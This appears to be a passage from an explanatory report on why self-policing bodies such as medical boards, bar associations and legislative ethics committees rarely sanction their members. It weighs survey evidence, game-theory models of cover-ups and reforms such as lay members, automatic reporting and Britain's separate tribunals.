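Fear of retribution probably depends on where a doctor works. About three-quarters of the hospital doctors who knew of such a colleague had reported the latest case, compared with 44% of those who practised alone or with one partner. Doctors in small practices often rely on colleagues to refer patients to them, so making an enemy could cost them income. They may also be less familiar with the reporting procedure. The survey didn't test either explanation.

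Graduates of foreign medical schools were also less likely to report than graduates of American ones (45% against 73%), perhaps because they feel less secure in the profession. Students may have even more to lose. *Health professions education and unprofessional behaviour in the global south*, a review of earlier research, describes students who feared that a formal report would damage their careers. In one study it covers, only 15.5% of students were willing to report unprofessional behaviour.

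The true share of doctors who keep quiet may be higher than a third, because some respondents won't have wanted to admit it. But nobody checked whether the colleagues really were incompetent. A commentator in NEJM Clinician thought some doctors hold back because incompetence is often hard to establish, and DesRoches and her colleagues accept that some cases may have been disagreements about a diagnosis or treatment.

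Even so, silence among colleagues explains only part of the low sanction rates in medicine. If every doctor in the survey had reported, reports would have risen by half. But medical boards had taken no action against 48% of the 17,054 doctors in the National Practitioner Data Bank whose hospitals had restricted their work, although other doctors had usually examined those cases already.

### Illinois after the Himmel decision

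One way to change these incentives is to punish insiders who stay silent. In 1988 the Illinois Supreme Court suspended a lawyer, James Himmel, for a year for failing to report another lawyer, John Casey, who had kept a client's settlement money. The client hired Himmel to recover the money, and he negotiated an agreement under which Casey would pay her $75,000 and she would not pursue criminal charges or professional discipline. Himmel said his client had not wanted him to report Casey, but the court did not accept this as an excuse.

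Himmel may have kept quiet for his client's sake rather than to spare a colleague. A client who wants her money back may prefer that the lawyer who took it, in this case Casey, keeps his licence and an income so that he can repay her. The duty to report protects Casey's future clients, who had no say in the agreement.

Illinois lawyers still call their reports about each other "Himmel" reports. These made up 10% of the 5,029 grievances in the *2018 Annual Report Highlights* of the state's Attorney Registration and Disciplinary Commission (ARDC), but they account for a much larger share of the cases that lead to formal charges. According to the ARDC, lawyers' reports led to a third of the formal complaints approved in 2013. ARDC's *2017 Annual Report Highlights* puts the share at 26% in 2014 and 56% in 2017.

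If lawyers filed a similar share of grievances in those earlier years, a lawyer's report was several times as likely as the average grievance to contribute to formal charges. This is plausible because lawyers know which conduct breaks the rules and what evidence a prosecutor needs. They may also report only the worst cases. Either way, a disciplinary body that doesn't hear from insiders loses some of its best leads.

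These figures can't show how much the Himmel decision achieved, because they date from 25 years or more after it. A fair test would compare the number of reports just before and just after 1988, ideally alongside a state where the law did not change. The decision also hasn't made the duty simple to follow. In 2025 the ARDC answered 2,224 calls to its ethics line, and it reports that the most common subject was still the duty to report misconduct by lawyers and judges.

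### Judging someone you will meet again

Thompson argues that legislators find it hard to judge colleagues whose help they will need again. The same could be true of other groups, but it should matter less on a state medical board, whose members will never have met most of the doctors they judge.

Recent cases in the House fit this explanation. Chuck Edwards had already dropped his re-election campaign when members censured him, and the three members named in the ethics committee's November findings were also about to leave. Their colleagues had little future cooperation to lose by condemning them. But the same pattern could appear even if members gave no thought to future dealings, because scandal often ends a political career before the committee finishes its work, and the committee has its own reason to publish findings before a Congress ends.

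Hospitals are harder to explain by insiders' future dealings with their colleagues. Hospital doctors may have shared patients and night shifts with the colleagues whose work they restricted, yet they imposed restrictions in thousands of cases where medical boards took no public action. Hospitals have other reasons to act, since they know more about a doctor's work and could be sued if the doctor injures another patient. The number of doctors they spared is also unknown. But future dealings clearly don't always prevent action, at least where inaction is expensive too.

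Insiders may also spare colleagues because they see themselves in the accused. Doctors know what it is like to make a mistake under pressure and can easily imagine losing a licence, while the patient is often only a name in the file. But in DesRoches and her colleagues' survey, "it could easily happen to you" was the least common reason for not reporting. People may not recognise this motive in themselves, or may not admit to it, so this result is only modest evidence against it.

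The Tennessee penalties that Allensworth and Gallagher describe fit the idea somewhat better, because the board was much more willing to let doctors keep working after improper prescribing than after sexual misconduct. A conscientious doctor can more easily imagine prescribing too many painkillers than abusing a patient. But improper prescribing ranges from poor judgement to drug dealing, so some of the milder penalties may have been deserved.

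Allensworth and Gallagher put more weight on inexperience. They argue that board members are busy volunteers who lack the training, regulatory expertise and clear standards the job requires. A doctor who has never judged a case may believe a contrite colleague even with no wish to protect the profession. Elizabeth Chiarello's *Barriers to Medical Board Discipline* (2021), which they cite, also goes beyond personal loyalty to describe cultural and organisational constraints on boards.

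Inexperience and fellow feeling should benefit any sympathetic colleague, however obscure, but influence protects fewer people. Thomas Girardi courted the California bar's staff with money, parties and jobs for their relatives, which few lawyers could afford to do. If influence is the problem, a body's overall sanction rate may look normal while a few powerful members escape punishment.

### The cost of admitting misconduct

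A public sanction also reveals that the group had a dishonest member, and customers may wonder whether other members are dishonest too. *A repeated game of self regulation* (Núñez Errázuriz, 2000) models a body that cares about its reputation and deals with the same customers year after year.

In the model, a member decides how much fraud to commit, weighing the gain against the risk of being discovered and penalized. The body decides how strictly to check the member, and stricter checks cost more. If it discovers fraud, it can admit this or hide it. Customers can't see the fraud or the checks, so they learn of fraud only if the body admits it or the news leaks. In the simplest version, they then buy less forever.

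This body never admits to fraud, because an admission is certain to drive customers away. A cover-up drives them away only if it leaks, and even then it does no more damage than an admission would.

The body may still check its members strictly, because it wants less fraud that could leak. It does so only if the extra yearly cost of strict checks, *c*, is low enough:

*c* < *g* × δγ(*p*₁ − *p*₂) / (1 − δ(1 − γ*p*₁))

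Here *g* is the yearly income the body loses after exposure, γ is the chance that a discovered fraud leaks, and δ is the value of next year's income relative to this year's. The chance that the body discovers fraud in a given year is *p*₁ with lax checks and *p*₂ with strict ones.

Suppose *g* is 10, δ is 0.9, *p*₁ is 0.5 and *p*₂ is 0.2. Strict checks are then worth nothing to the body if no discovered frauds leak, up to 1.9 a year if one in ten leaks, and up to 4.2 a year if half leak.

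Under the formula, strict checks are worthwhile for the body only if *p*₁ is larger than *p*₂, meaning that it discovers fraud less often when it checks strictly. This can happen because members commit less fraud when they expect to be caught. But if that effect is too small, strict checks uncover more secrets that could leak, and the body is better off not looking. A body might therefore fail to investigate even if it has no particular wish to protect the accused.

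Low expectations can also become permanent. If customers assume the body does nothing, the price they pay already reflects that, so the body has no reputation to lose and no reason to start checking its members.

Self-policing bodies sometimes admit misconduct, contrary to the prediction that they never do. Medical boards publish orders against doctors, and the House ethics committee published findings against three members in November 2026. One likely reason is that an exposed cover-up usually does more damage than an honest admission, while Núñez Errázuriz assumed that the two were equally damaging.

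A simple rule illustrates why this matters. Suppose a body cares only about its reputation. Let *D* be the harm from admitting misconduct, *L* the harm from an exposed cover-up and *r* the chance that a cover-up is exposed. The body punishes openly when

*D* < *rL*

If the body loses 2 by admitting wrongdoing (*D*) and 10 if a cover-up is exposed (*L*), it acts only when the chance of exposure (*r*) is above 0.2. At 0.1, it loses 1 on average from a cover-up and 2 from an admission, so it keeps quiet. If *D* and *L* are equal, as in Núñez Errázuriz's model, it never acts, because *r* would have to be above 1.

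The rule is an illustration, and nobody has measured *D*, *L* or *r* for a real body. It omits several things that could change the result:

- Members of the body may want to punish misconduct because it is wrong, or to protect future victims.
- A penalty can deter other members, and a body known for strictness may gain customers, in which case *D* could be negative.
- Investigations cost money, and a powerful member may fight back.
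- The body can issue a private warning instead of choosing between public punishment and silence.
- The officials who hide a case may have retired by the time it comes out, so that their successors suffer the harm.

### How lax enforcement can raise members' income

A body may also go easy on its members for financial reasons. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty modelled a body that enforces rules against fraud and wants its members to do as well as possible in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (2005). They had in mind organisations such as the New York Stock Exchange, to which the American government delegated some regulation of financial markets.

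In one model, a client hires an agent to make an investment. Only the agent sees how well it turns out, so the agent can report a poor result and keep the difference. The client can discourage this by paying a generous fee when the agent reports a good result. Threatening an investigation and a penalty is cheaper for the client, but the self-policing body decides how often to investigate. If it rarely does, clients have to pay larger fees to keep agents honest, so the agents, who are its members, earn more. If it stopped investigating altogether, it would lose money because some clients would take their business elsewhere.

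The government can add its own investigations, which cost more. Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, turned the model into a laboratory game. Volunteers played the body and the government, and earned points according to the profits of agents and clients. In the main version, the body moved first and chose what share of poor results to investigate. The table shows what each choice should lead to if the government then makes its best response:

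| Share the body investigates | Body's points with no government | Share the government adds | Body's points with government | Clients' points with government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 67% | 8 | 6 |
| 32% | 17 | 32% | 10 | 9 |
| 67% | 11 | 0% | 11 | 13 |

In the model, a self-policing body does best by investigating 32% of poor results if the government isn't watching. If the government is watching, the body does best by investigating 67%, just enough to keep the government from stepping in. The volunteers' choices supported the model's predictions.

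This good outcome depends on the government knowing how strict the body really is. Van Koten (2018), in *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation*, examined what happens if the body can announce strict checks and then make fewer. The government can no longer rely on the announcement, so it investigates for itself, and the body leaves all the checking to the government. In the game above, this is the first row of the table, where clients get 6 points instead of 13. Laboratory tests supported this prediction too.

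Clients could also punish dishonest agents by avoiding them. But *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) shows that a self-policing body's own investigations can crowd out this penalty and leave clients worse off.

In the 2005 model, counting sanctions would not show how lenient a self-policing body is. Clients always pay agents enough to keep them honest, so nobody cheats and the body punishes nobody, whether it investigates 32% of poor results or 67%. Lax enforcement harms clients because they have to pay higher fees to keep agents honest.

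The models show that a self-interested body could behave this way, but not that medical boards or bar authorities do. The argument about fees fits brokers best, because patients rarely pay a surgeon extra for being honest about the result, and senators have no clients who can take their business elsewhere. Reputation is a more plausible motive across all these bodies, although outsiders can't easily tell whether a body kept a case quiet to protect itself or an innocent person.

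### Innocent explanations

Many complaints concern matters that a body may reasonably handle without a sanction or that fall outside its rules. In Illinois, 45% of grievances in 2025 alleged neglect, incompetence or poor communication, according to ARDC's *2025 Annual Report Highlights*. Dishonesty featured in 65% of the 48 formal complaints the commission filed that year.

The commission also now has a policy of emphasising education and early help, and of reserving discipline for cases where it is necessary to protect the public and preserve trust in the profession. It filed 118 formal complaints in 2014 and fewer than half as many in 2025. The policy may have contributed to that fall, which would then reflect a deliberate choice rather than a series of favours. Whether it was a good choice depends on how the lawyers who received help behaved afterwards.

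Proof is another obstacle. If the evidence makes it 60% likely that a lawyer stole from a client, a body that needs clear and convincing evidence has to drop the case, even if its members privately believe the client. The State Bar Court in California disciplines lawyers in most of the cases it finishes, but prosecutors may never file the doubtful cases, so this doesn't show that proof is easy. Medical boards have a weaker excuse, since most of them only have to find that a violation is more likely than not.

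A shortage of staff can let members go unpunished, as favouritism does, and may have done so in Girardi's case. Law and Hansen found that medical boards with more staff discipline more doctors, which suggests that some boards would do more if they had the staff. In Illinois, the workload is growing quickly. The ARDC reports that grievances rose by more than 18% in 2025 and by 44% from 2020.

A shortage of resources is a less convincing explanation for the Senate ethics committee, whose staff had time to answer thousands of requests for advice in 2025. Insiders also sometimes help create the shortage. Doctors on medical boards have a reason to keep licence fees low, and senators vote on their own ethics committee's funding. If members of a profession keep its enforcement budget low, its investigators may treat every case fairly and still leave much of the misconduct unpunished.

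## Do outside members make a board stricter?

Two studies that followed American medical boards over time do not support the theory that boards with fewer doctors punish more because doctors go easy on each other. One found that members of the public had no detectable effect, and the other linked a larger share of them to less discipline. Public members never held a majority on the boards in either study, so the results can't show what a board run by outsiders would do. Patient-safety campaigners have long wanted more public members on state medical boards because they expect more balanced discipline, according to the Oregon television station KGW. Britain has gone further than the American boards in the studies, giving outsiders half the votes on one disciplinary body and moving the judgment of doctors to a separate tribunal.

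### Comparing each board with its own past

Law and Hansen asked whether medical boards punish more when they have more public members, more staff or more freedom from state government. They used a method called fixed effects, which removes the influence of anything that affected every board equally in the same year. Suppose a board becomes independent of its state's health department, and its rate rises from six disciplinary actions per 1,000 doctors to nine. If the rate at boards whose status didn't change rose from seven to eight over the same years, they would attribute two of the three extra actions to independence.

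The boards took an average of 7.05 actions a year per 1,000 doctors, counting everything from reprimands to revocations. The table shows how that rate varied with each change in a board. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, calculated here from the published standard errors.

| Change in the board | Change in yearly actions per 1,000 doctors | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Becomes independent of state government | +1.66 | −0.10 to +3.42 |
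| One more board member per 1,000 doctors | +1.14 | +0.43 to +1.85 |
| One more full-time employee per 1,000 doctors | +0.28 | −0.03 to +0.59 |
| Public members' share rises by 10 percentage points | +0.50 | −0.59 to +1.59 |

Independence raised discipline by about 24% of the average. The increase was clearest in licence restrictions, while the effect on licence removals was too uncertain to determine. Each extra board member was associated with about one more disciplinary action a year, and each extra employee with about one more every three and a half years.

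The evidence is strongest for board size. The results for independence and staff pass only a loose statistical test, since both ranges just include zero. When Law and Hansen allowed each board to have its own long-term trend, independence and size still mattered, but the effect of staff was no longer clear. They also found no sign that boards changed their structure in response to earlier changes in discipline.

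The estimate for public members is positive but very imprecise. The data are consistent with both an 8% drop in discipline and a 22% rise when a public member replaces one doctor in ten. Public members may still make a difference, but any effect was too small or too inconsistent for Law and Hansen to detect from the modest changes that boards made in those years.

Independent boards, meaning those free from state oversight, seem to have punished doctors more than other boards did. This is stronger evidence against the usual suspicion of self-policing, because independent boards should have punished less if doctors used them to protect each other.

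### Why doctors became stricter with each other

Law and Hansen explain this with the history of American health insurance. Boards disciplined about 0.06% of doctors a year in the 1960s and still only 0.14% in 1981. The eight-fold rise by the mid-1990s coincided with the spread of managed care, in which insurers control costs by reviewing whether a treatment is necessary. By 1995 more than 80% of doctors were affiliated with a managed care organisation.

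Doctors resented these reviews, and medical boards claimed the power to examine them. Insurers replied that coverage decisions were a business matter for state insurance departments. The courts sided with Arizona's medical board in a case that doctors followed nationally. Law and Hansen argue that the dispute made doctors and their boards more anxious about the profession's reputation, so policing colleagues came to serve doctors' own interests.

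This is plausible but has little statistical support. States where managed care grew faster in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, did not discipline more doctors. Medicaid is only part of the market, though, and managed care may have changed boards everywhere before the data begin in 1993. Managed care was also only one of several pressures on boards in those years.

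Public members may have had little to add by the 1990s if outside scrutiny had already made doctors stricter. Consistent with this, Dolan and Urban, whose work Law and Hansen discuss, found that boards with more participation by non-doctors disciplined more between 1960 and 1977, when few people were watching medical boards. But they didn't compare each board with its own past, so their result may reflect other differences between states.

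### Discipline and the politics of state legislatures

In *Directing Discipline*, Lillvis and McGrath (2016) extended Law and Hansen's data to cover 65 boards from 1993 to 2006 and asked whether the boards followed the wishes of state legislators. They scored each legislature from conservative to liberal using its members' votes, and assumed that liberals want more regulation of doctors.

A legislature's politics had no clear effect on discipline unless one party controlled both chambers and the governorship. Under one-party control, a typical shift to the left (one standard deviation) was associated with about 1.7 more disciplinary actions per 1,000 doctors, or 22 more a year at an average board. A shift to the right was associated with a similar decrease. Party labels alone did not predict disciplinary rates, perhaps because Democrats in one state can be more conservative than Democrats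 in another.

California shows why united control might matter. For most of a decade its legislature wanted more discipline, but until 2011 it had to compete with a Republican governor, Arnold Schwarzenegger, who chose board members and cut the board's resources. In 2012, when a Democrat, Jerry Brown, was governor, the *Los Angeles Times* linked 0.1% of southern California's doctors to 17% of the area's deaths from prescription drugs. Legislators threatened to dissolve the board and introduced a bill to give its disciplinary work to the attorney general. The board promised to fill 14.5 vacant posts and to use the state's prescription database to look for reckless prescribers.

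Lillvis and McGrath also expected full-time, well-staffed legislatures to have more influence than part-time ones. Their evidence is weak. The effect was statistically clearer in states with full-time legislatures, but the estimated effect was larger in the other states.

Boards discipline more when they are independent of the state, and they also follow the state's politicians. Both findings can be true because the two studies measure different kinds of control. Even when a board is independent, the legislature still writes the law it works under, can change its budget and can abolish it. A board may therefore decide every case by itself and still become stricter because it fears what legislators will do next year. Lillvis and McGrath included both factors in the same analysis and found both effects, which is the best evidence that they are compatible. They could not tell whether legislators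 influenced boards through threats, money or appointments.

Political pressure is also not a reliable way to make a board stricter, because a conservative legislature seems to push the other way.

Boards with a larger share of public members disciplined fewer doctors, the opposite of what campaigners expect. In the main analysis, a 10-percentage-point increase in that share was associated with 1.5 fewer disciplinary actions per 1,000 doctors, a fall of about a fifth. Lillvis and McGrath take this as support for professional autonomy, but it does not establish that public members protect doctors. In another version of the analysis, which used party control instead of ideology and covered more years, the estimate shrank by almost two-thirds and was no longer distinguishable from zero. A state might also add public members after a scandal, when discipline is unusually high and about to fall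 anyway.

### Why a few public members may change little

The simplest explanation is that boards have too few public members. They held an average of 22% of the seats in Law and Hansen's data, and *Organizational Professionalism*, an article on medical councils in several countries, gives a similar figure of about 24%. On a board like Arizona's, with eight doctors and four public members, a majority is seven votes. If all four public members want to revoke a licence, they still need three doctors to agree. Replacing one doctor with a fifth public member would reduce that to two, which changes the result only when almost every doctor opposes the penalty.

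Law and Hansen thought public members might have more influence than this suggests, because they understood that boards usually look for near-unanimity. But seeking consensus also gives doctors more power to block a penalty, so it could make boards either stricter or more lenient.

A board with a public majority would be a better test, and there have been calls for one. Clark (2021), in *Is This Medical Board Headed for a Shake Up?*, reported that all but a few of the California board's 15 members thought the public should hold most of the seats. Many of those in favour were doctors. Three years later, Allensworth and Gallagher found only one state, Rhode Island, whose law creates a medical board without a majority of medical professionals.

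Counting seats can exaggerate the role of public members, because their seats are sometimes empty. Allensworth (2017), in *Foxes at the Henhouse*, surveyed the laws behind 1,790 state licensing boards, which regulate everyone from doctors to auctioneers. For 1,515 of them (85%), the law requires a majority of members to be licensed by the board. She then read hundreds of sets of minutes from more than 80 boards and found that public members' seats were disproportionately vacant. One public seat on Connecticut's board for shorthand reporters had been empty for five years. At several meetings of New Jersey's court reporting board, the only people present were two court reporters.

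Some boards also restrict what public members can vote on, most often decisions about discipline and who may join the profession. These examples come mainly from small boards for occupations other than medicine, and Allensworth did not choose them at random, so medical boards may be better attended. Still, they show that seats reserved for the public by law can be empty.

Public members of medical boards may depend on the doctors beside them to judge medical questions. More than half of these public members have no measurable medical background, according to the charity Patient Safety Learning's summary of a survey by Doug Wojcieszak. A retired teacher who hears that a surgeon's technique was reasonable has little basis for disagreeing. Wojcieszak proposes seeking public members who know about medicine, especially patient safety. That knowledge would help them challenge the doctors, but people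 who have spent a career in hospitals may also share the doctors' sympathies.

Medical knowledge matters less in a case about fraud or sexual abuse, so public members should be able to judge one as well as anyone. But they lack training and information, as the doctors do. In a book quoted in Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Professional Licensing Doesn't Work*, Allensworth writes that the system gives board members "too little information, and asks them to go with their gut".

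How members are chosen may also matter. In dozens of states, the governor must pick some boards' professional members from a list drawn up by the profession's association, according to Slivinski's *Choosing the Gatekeepers*, a report for the Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian law firm. Public members don't normally come from such lists. Little is known about how governors find them, and Allensworth and Gallagher suspect political patronage. Someone given a seat as a favour may have no particular interest in medical discipline.

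Public members of most medical boards vote only when a case reaches judgment, so they can't punish a doctor whose case someone else has already closed. Even a public majority would have this problem if doctors still controlled screening.

### Giving outsiders a whole stage

Instead of adding outside voting members, a self-policing body can make outsiders responsible for a whole stage, such as the investigation, the judgment or the appeal. The bodies below divide these jobs very differently.

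| Body | Who investigates | Who judges | Who can change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most American medical boards | Staff, advised by doctors | A board with a majority of doctors | Courts, but only in the doctor's favour |
| US House of Representatives | An outside office, then members | Members | The full House |
| British House of Commons, 2021 | An outside commissioner | Seven MPs and seven outsiders | The full House |
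| Britain's medical regulator | Its own staff | A separate tribunal | Courts, in either direction |

Each arrangement leaves a different gap. An outside investigator, such as the Office of Congressional Conduct, can uncover a case that insiders then drop. Outside judges can be strict only with the cases that reach them. An outside appeal can correct a lenient decision if someone other than the accused can bring it, but at American medical boards no one else can. A single outsider with one vote on a medical board or an AI company's board may control none of these stages.

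### Britain's tribunal for doctors

For about 150 years the General Medical Council (GMC), which registers British doctors, also judged them, much as an American board does. Doctors elected most of its members. A series of scandals undermined this system. In the worst, a family doctor named Harold Shipman murdered hundreds of his patients. The GMC removed him from the medical register only after a court had sentenced him to life in prison. A public inquiry concluded that wherever the GMC's procedures allowed discretion, it had put fairness to doctors ahead of protecting patients.

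The government then changed almost every part of the system. Half the GMC's governing council are now lay members (people from outside the profession), and all council members are appointed through open competition. The GMC still investigates complaints, but in 2004 it began using pairs of case examiners, one doctor and one lay person, to decide which cases should go to a hearing.

Since 2012 the Medical Practitioners Tribunal Service has held the hearings. The GMC pays for it, but it makes its own decisions. Its panels combine doctors with lawyers and other lay people, all of them paid, trained and selected on merit. The panels follow detailed guidance on which penalty fits which conduct, whereas most American boards work from a broad instruction to protect the public.

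Allensworth and Gallagher found that British panels removed or suspended doctors in a much larger share of their cases than Tennessee's medical board did, and they recommend the British model for all the American professions. But their figures can't show how much of the difference came from lay members, because Britain introduced training, pay, written standards and separate judges at the same time, and any of these might make a panel stricter. Allensworth and Gallagher also had no comparable figures from before the reforms. Their comparison is therefore better evidence for the reforms as a whole than for any one of them.

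The British system also lets the regulator, the GMC, appeal against decisions it considers too lenient, but an appeal can produce a penalty that a higher court considers too harsh. In 2017 a tribunal suspended Hadiza Bawa-Garba for a year. She was a trainee paediatrician whom a jury had convicted of gross negligence manslaughter after the death of a six-year-old boy. The GMC appealed, and the High Court struck her off the register in January 2018. The Court of Appeal restored the suspension that August. Many doctors had protested that she was taking the blame for an understaffed hospital's failures.

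### Lay members in the House of Commons

The British Parliament has moved further from self-policing than Congress has. An independent official, the Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards, investigates MPs. The Committee on Standards then judges the case and recommends a penalty. In 2021 the committee had seven MPs and seven lay members, who had gained full voting rights in 2019. The chair, an MP, voted only to break a tie, so when everyone attended, the lay members had seven votes and the other MPs had six. But the House of Commons still had to approve any suspension.

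That last step mattered in the case of Owen Paterson, a Conservative MP and former cabinet minister. Two companies were together paying him more than £100,000 a year. After a two-year investigation, the commissioner, Kathryn Stone, found that he had repeatedly lobbied ministers and officials on their behalf. In October 2021 the committee called his lobbying "an egregious case of paid advocacy" and recommended suspending him for 30 sitting days. Any suspension of ten or more sitting days allows voters to petition for a new election in the MP's constituency, so Paterson could have lost his seat.

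Paterson said he had been raising concerns about food safety, and complained that the commissioner had not interviewed his witnesses. His supporters objected that he had no proper right of appeal. On 3 November the government told its MPs to back a plan to pause his case and have a new committee, with a Conservative majority and no lay members, review the disciplinary system. The plan passed by 250 votes to 232.

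Opposition parties refused to join the new committee, and the press and many Conservatives were furious. The government abandoned the plan the next day, and Paterson announced his resignation. On 16 November the Commons reversed its decision and approved the original committee's report, but Paterson had left Parliament and could no longer be suspended. The Liberal Democrats won his seat in December.

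Outsiders had investigated Paterson and held half the seats on the committee that judged him, but MPs set the result aside anyway. They backed down only after public anger. The outsiders' work still mattered, because the published findings gave critics a detailed case to cite. The affair shows that MPs could overrule the committee, but it was unusual, since the Commons normally accepts the committee's recommendations.

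The complaint about appeals had some merit, whatever the motives behind it, and in October 2022 the Commons created a formal right of appeal. MPs can now appeal against the committee's decisions to the Independent Expert Panel, which has no MPs on it and was already deciding penalties in cases of bullying, harassment and sexual misconduct. The Commons must still vote on a suspension.

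## Which rules and outside pressures make a reluctant body act?

A self-policing body acts more often when evidence reaches it without a complaint, and most often when a court has already established the facts. At the California bar over six years, a bank's notice of an overdrawn client account was nearly three times as likely as an ordinary complaint to end in discipline, and a court's notice that it had penalised a lawyer was seven times as likely. Outside pressure has a more mixed record. England and Wales transferred the regulation of lawyers from the profession to a new regulator, which received over 100 reports about one law firm and still failed to protect the firm's clients. Among companies, self-policing has worked best where government inspectors backed it.

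### Reports that need no complaint

Most bodies wait for someone to complain, and many victims never do. Automatic reporting avoids this problem by requiring a third party that already has the evidence to report it. In California, for example, a bank must tell the State Bar whenever someone presents a payment that a lawyer's trust account can't cover, even if the bank pays it anyway. The client doesn't have to know that anything is wrong, and nobody has to accuse a colleague.

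Figures from the State Bar of California allow a comparison of several kinds of report over the six years to June 2025:

| What reached the bar | Number | Cases that ended in discipline | Discipline per 100 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 82,360 | 1,404 | 1.7 |
| Insurers' notices of claims for damages | 1,447 | 0 | 0 |
| Banks' overdraft notices | 6,944 | 320 | 4.6 |
| Courts' notices that a judge had penalised a lawyer | 457 | 55 | 12.0 |

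(The rates are approximate. Some of the discipline came from reports that arrived before the six years began, and some recent cases are still open.)

An overdraft can result from theft or an arithmetic mistake, so a rate of 4.6% isn't obviously too low. In the latest year banks sent 738 notices, about half as many as two years earlier, and the bar thinks its record-keeping training is the likely reason. The bar closed 511 overdraft cases with no action and 407 with a step milder than discipline, usually a letter of advice. Another 46 ended in discipline, most of them begun by notices from earlier years. Prosecutors filed only 13 new overdraft cases in the State Bar Court, down from 50 the year before, so the discipline figure will probably fall soon.

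Automatic reporting ensures that a body knows about a problem, but someone still has to decide to pursue it. Insurers must tell the bar when a client claims damages from a lawyer for fraud or negligence. Prosecutors took none of these notices to court in six years, and in the latest year they closed half of them within about eight days. A claim is only an allegation, and a client with a strong case may also file a complaint, which the bar would count separately. But medical boards also often take no action on insurers' reports, even though those concern actual malpractice payments.

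Overdraft notices also miss some thefts. A lawyer who pays earlier clients with later clients' money can keep the account above zero for years.

### Facts that a court has already established

A criminal conviction spares a disciplinary body most of the investigation and leaves colleagues little room to doubt the victim. In California, the record of a conviction is conclusive proof of guilt in disciplinary proceedings, so the State Bar Court mainly has to choose the penalty. In the year to June 2025, felony cases reached that court an average of 76 days after the conviction, compared with 770 days for cases that began with a complaint. The 76 days exclude the time the criminal courts had already spent, so the rule saves the bar more time than it saves the public. The State Bar Court disbarred the lawyer in 18 of the 27 felony cases it finished that year.

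California also suspends lawyers convicted of felonies while their appeals continue. The House's code of conduct is weaker and says only that members convicted of a serious crime should refrain from voting.

A medical board can use another state's disciplinary order as it would a conviction, so it doesn't have to find the patients and witnesses again. Boards can look up these orders in the National Practitioner Data Bank. But if the first state was too lenient, the second has little discipline to copy.

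Relying on courts can also lead a body to delay acting. The Senate's ethics committee deferred to prosecutors in the Menendez case and lost jurisdiction soon after the verdict. By contrast, the California bar acted against Girardi once his firm had collapsed, and the state supreme court disbarred him two years before a jury convicted him.

### Publishing the findings

A body that has to publish its evidence can still spare a colleague, but voters or customers can see that it did. When the Office of Congressional Conduct recommends further review of a case, House rules generally require the ethics committee to publish the Office's report within about 90 days, or later if the committee opens a full investigation. This helps explain why the Office's cases have led to far more public reports than the Senate committee's. In the reputation model, such a rule would raise the chance that a cover-up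 is exposed.

Since 1987, American manufacturers have had to report their toxic chemical emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which publishes the figures for each site. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), found that the chemical industry's emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly 50% between 1987 and 1996. Lenox attributed the industry's improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). It is unclear how much of the fall was due to publication, because every large plant had to report, which left no similar plants with unpublished emissions for comparison, and the companies supplied the figures themselves.

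Publication can harm people who were wrongly accused, and a body that must publish every finding may prefer not to make one. But publication works even after the accused has left. The House Ethics Committee published its findings on Representative Matt Gaetz in December 2024, about six weeks after he resigned.

### Power that survives a resignation

Bodies treat members who leave in the middle of a case very differently:

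| Body | What happens if the accused leaves | Does the departure count as a sanction? |
|---|---|---|
| US House and Senate | The ethics committee loses jurisdiction | No |
| British House of Commons | MPs can no longer suspend the accused | No |
| California bar | Resigning with charges pending opens a separate case | No |
| Washington State bar | The lawyer can resign in lieu of discipline, which leaves a permanent public record | Yes |
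| State medical boards | The board reports the surrendered licence to the national data bank | Yes |

The Washington State Bar Association's *WSBA Discipline System Annual Report* lists 46 disciplinary actions against lawyers in 2025, including seven disbarments and six resignations in lieu of discipline. If the bar left out resignations like these, as Congress does, its figures would not include those six lawyers.

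The effect is larger in medicine, where Oshel and Steinbrook count a licence surrendered under investigation as a serious action. Surrenders made up 108 of the 227 serious penalties in Pennsylvania's figures for its M.D. board from 2021 to 2025. If a board lost jurisdiction whenever a doctor gave up a licence, it would look about half as strict, even if it removed the same doctors from practice.

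These rules also affect what the accused gains by leaving. A doctor who surrenders a licence while under investigation must expect boards in other states to find out. Former members of Congress need no licence for their next job, and there is no database to warn their employers. Expulsion has no effect on a member who has already resigned, as the House found with three resignations in April 2026. A published finding would still matter, as would a fine if the law allowed one.

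A hospital can avoid even a good rule on resignations during an investigation by letting a doctor resign just before the investigation begins. A rule that applied from the day of the complaint would be harder to avoid, but it would also flag some doctors who left for innocent reasons.

### England and Wales take control away from the profession

A profession that fears losing the right to police itself has a reason to be stricter. California's medical board promised to fill vacant posts after legislators threatened to dissolve it. But such a threat works only if people believe it, and the government in England and Wales eventually carried one out.

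The Law Society used to lobby for solicitors, who make up most of the lawyers in England and Wales, while also regulating them and handling complaints from their clients. In 2004 David Clementi, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, reviewed the system for the government and recommended separating these jobs. Parliament did so in the Legal Services Act 2007, which also created the Legal Services Board to supervise the regulators of each branch of the profession. The Board must have a lay chair and a lay majority.

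The Law Society is still formally the approved regulator for solicitors, but it delegates the work to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), as the Legal Services Board's *Statement of Censure in respect of the Solicitors Regulation Authority* (2026) explains. A separate tribunal decides whether to strike solicitors off, and an ombudsman handles complaints about poor service. Solicitors still pay for the system through their fees.

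The Law Society was reluctant to give up control of the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA). In 2018, the Legal Services Board formally censured the Society for breaking the rules on separation from the SRA, according to *UK Legal Services Board sanctions Solicitors Regulation Authority* (So, 2026).

More recently the Board has had to act against the SRA itself, after several law firms collapsed:

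- **Axiom Ince** grew quickly through mergers, and its owner held several of the firm's key compliance roles. When it stopped trading in October 2023, about £60 million of clients' money was missing and about 1,400 people lost their jobs, according to the Legal Services Board's *LSB orders SRA actions after £60m client money loss at Axiom Ince*.
- **SSB Group**, a Sheffield firm, promised clients that they would pay nothing if they lost. It went into administration in January 2024, and many of them then faced unexpected costs. The SRA had received more than 100 reports about SSB, according to the Legal Services Board's *Solicitors regulator censured over failures to protect SSB Law consumers*.
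- **PM Law Group** collapsed in February 2026, which added to the Board's doubts about whether the SRA steps in soon enough.

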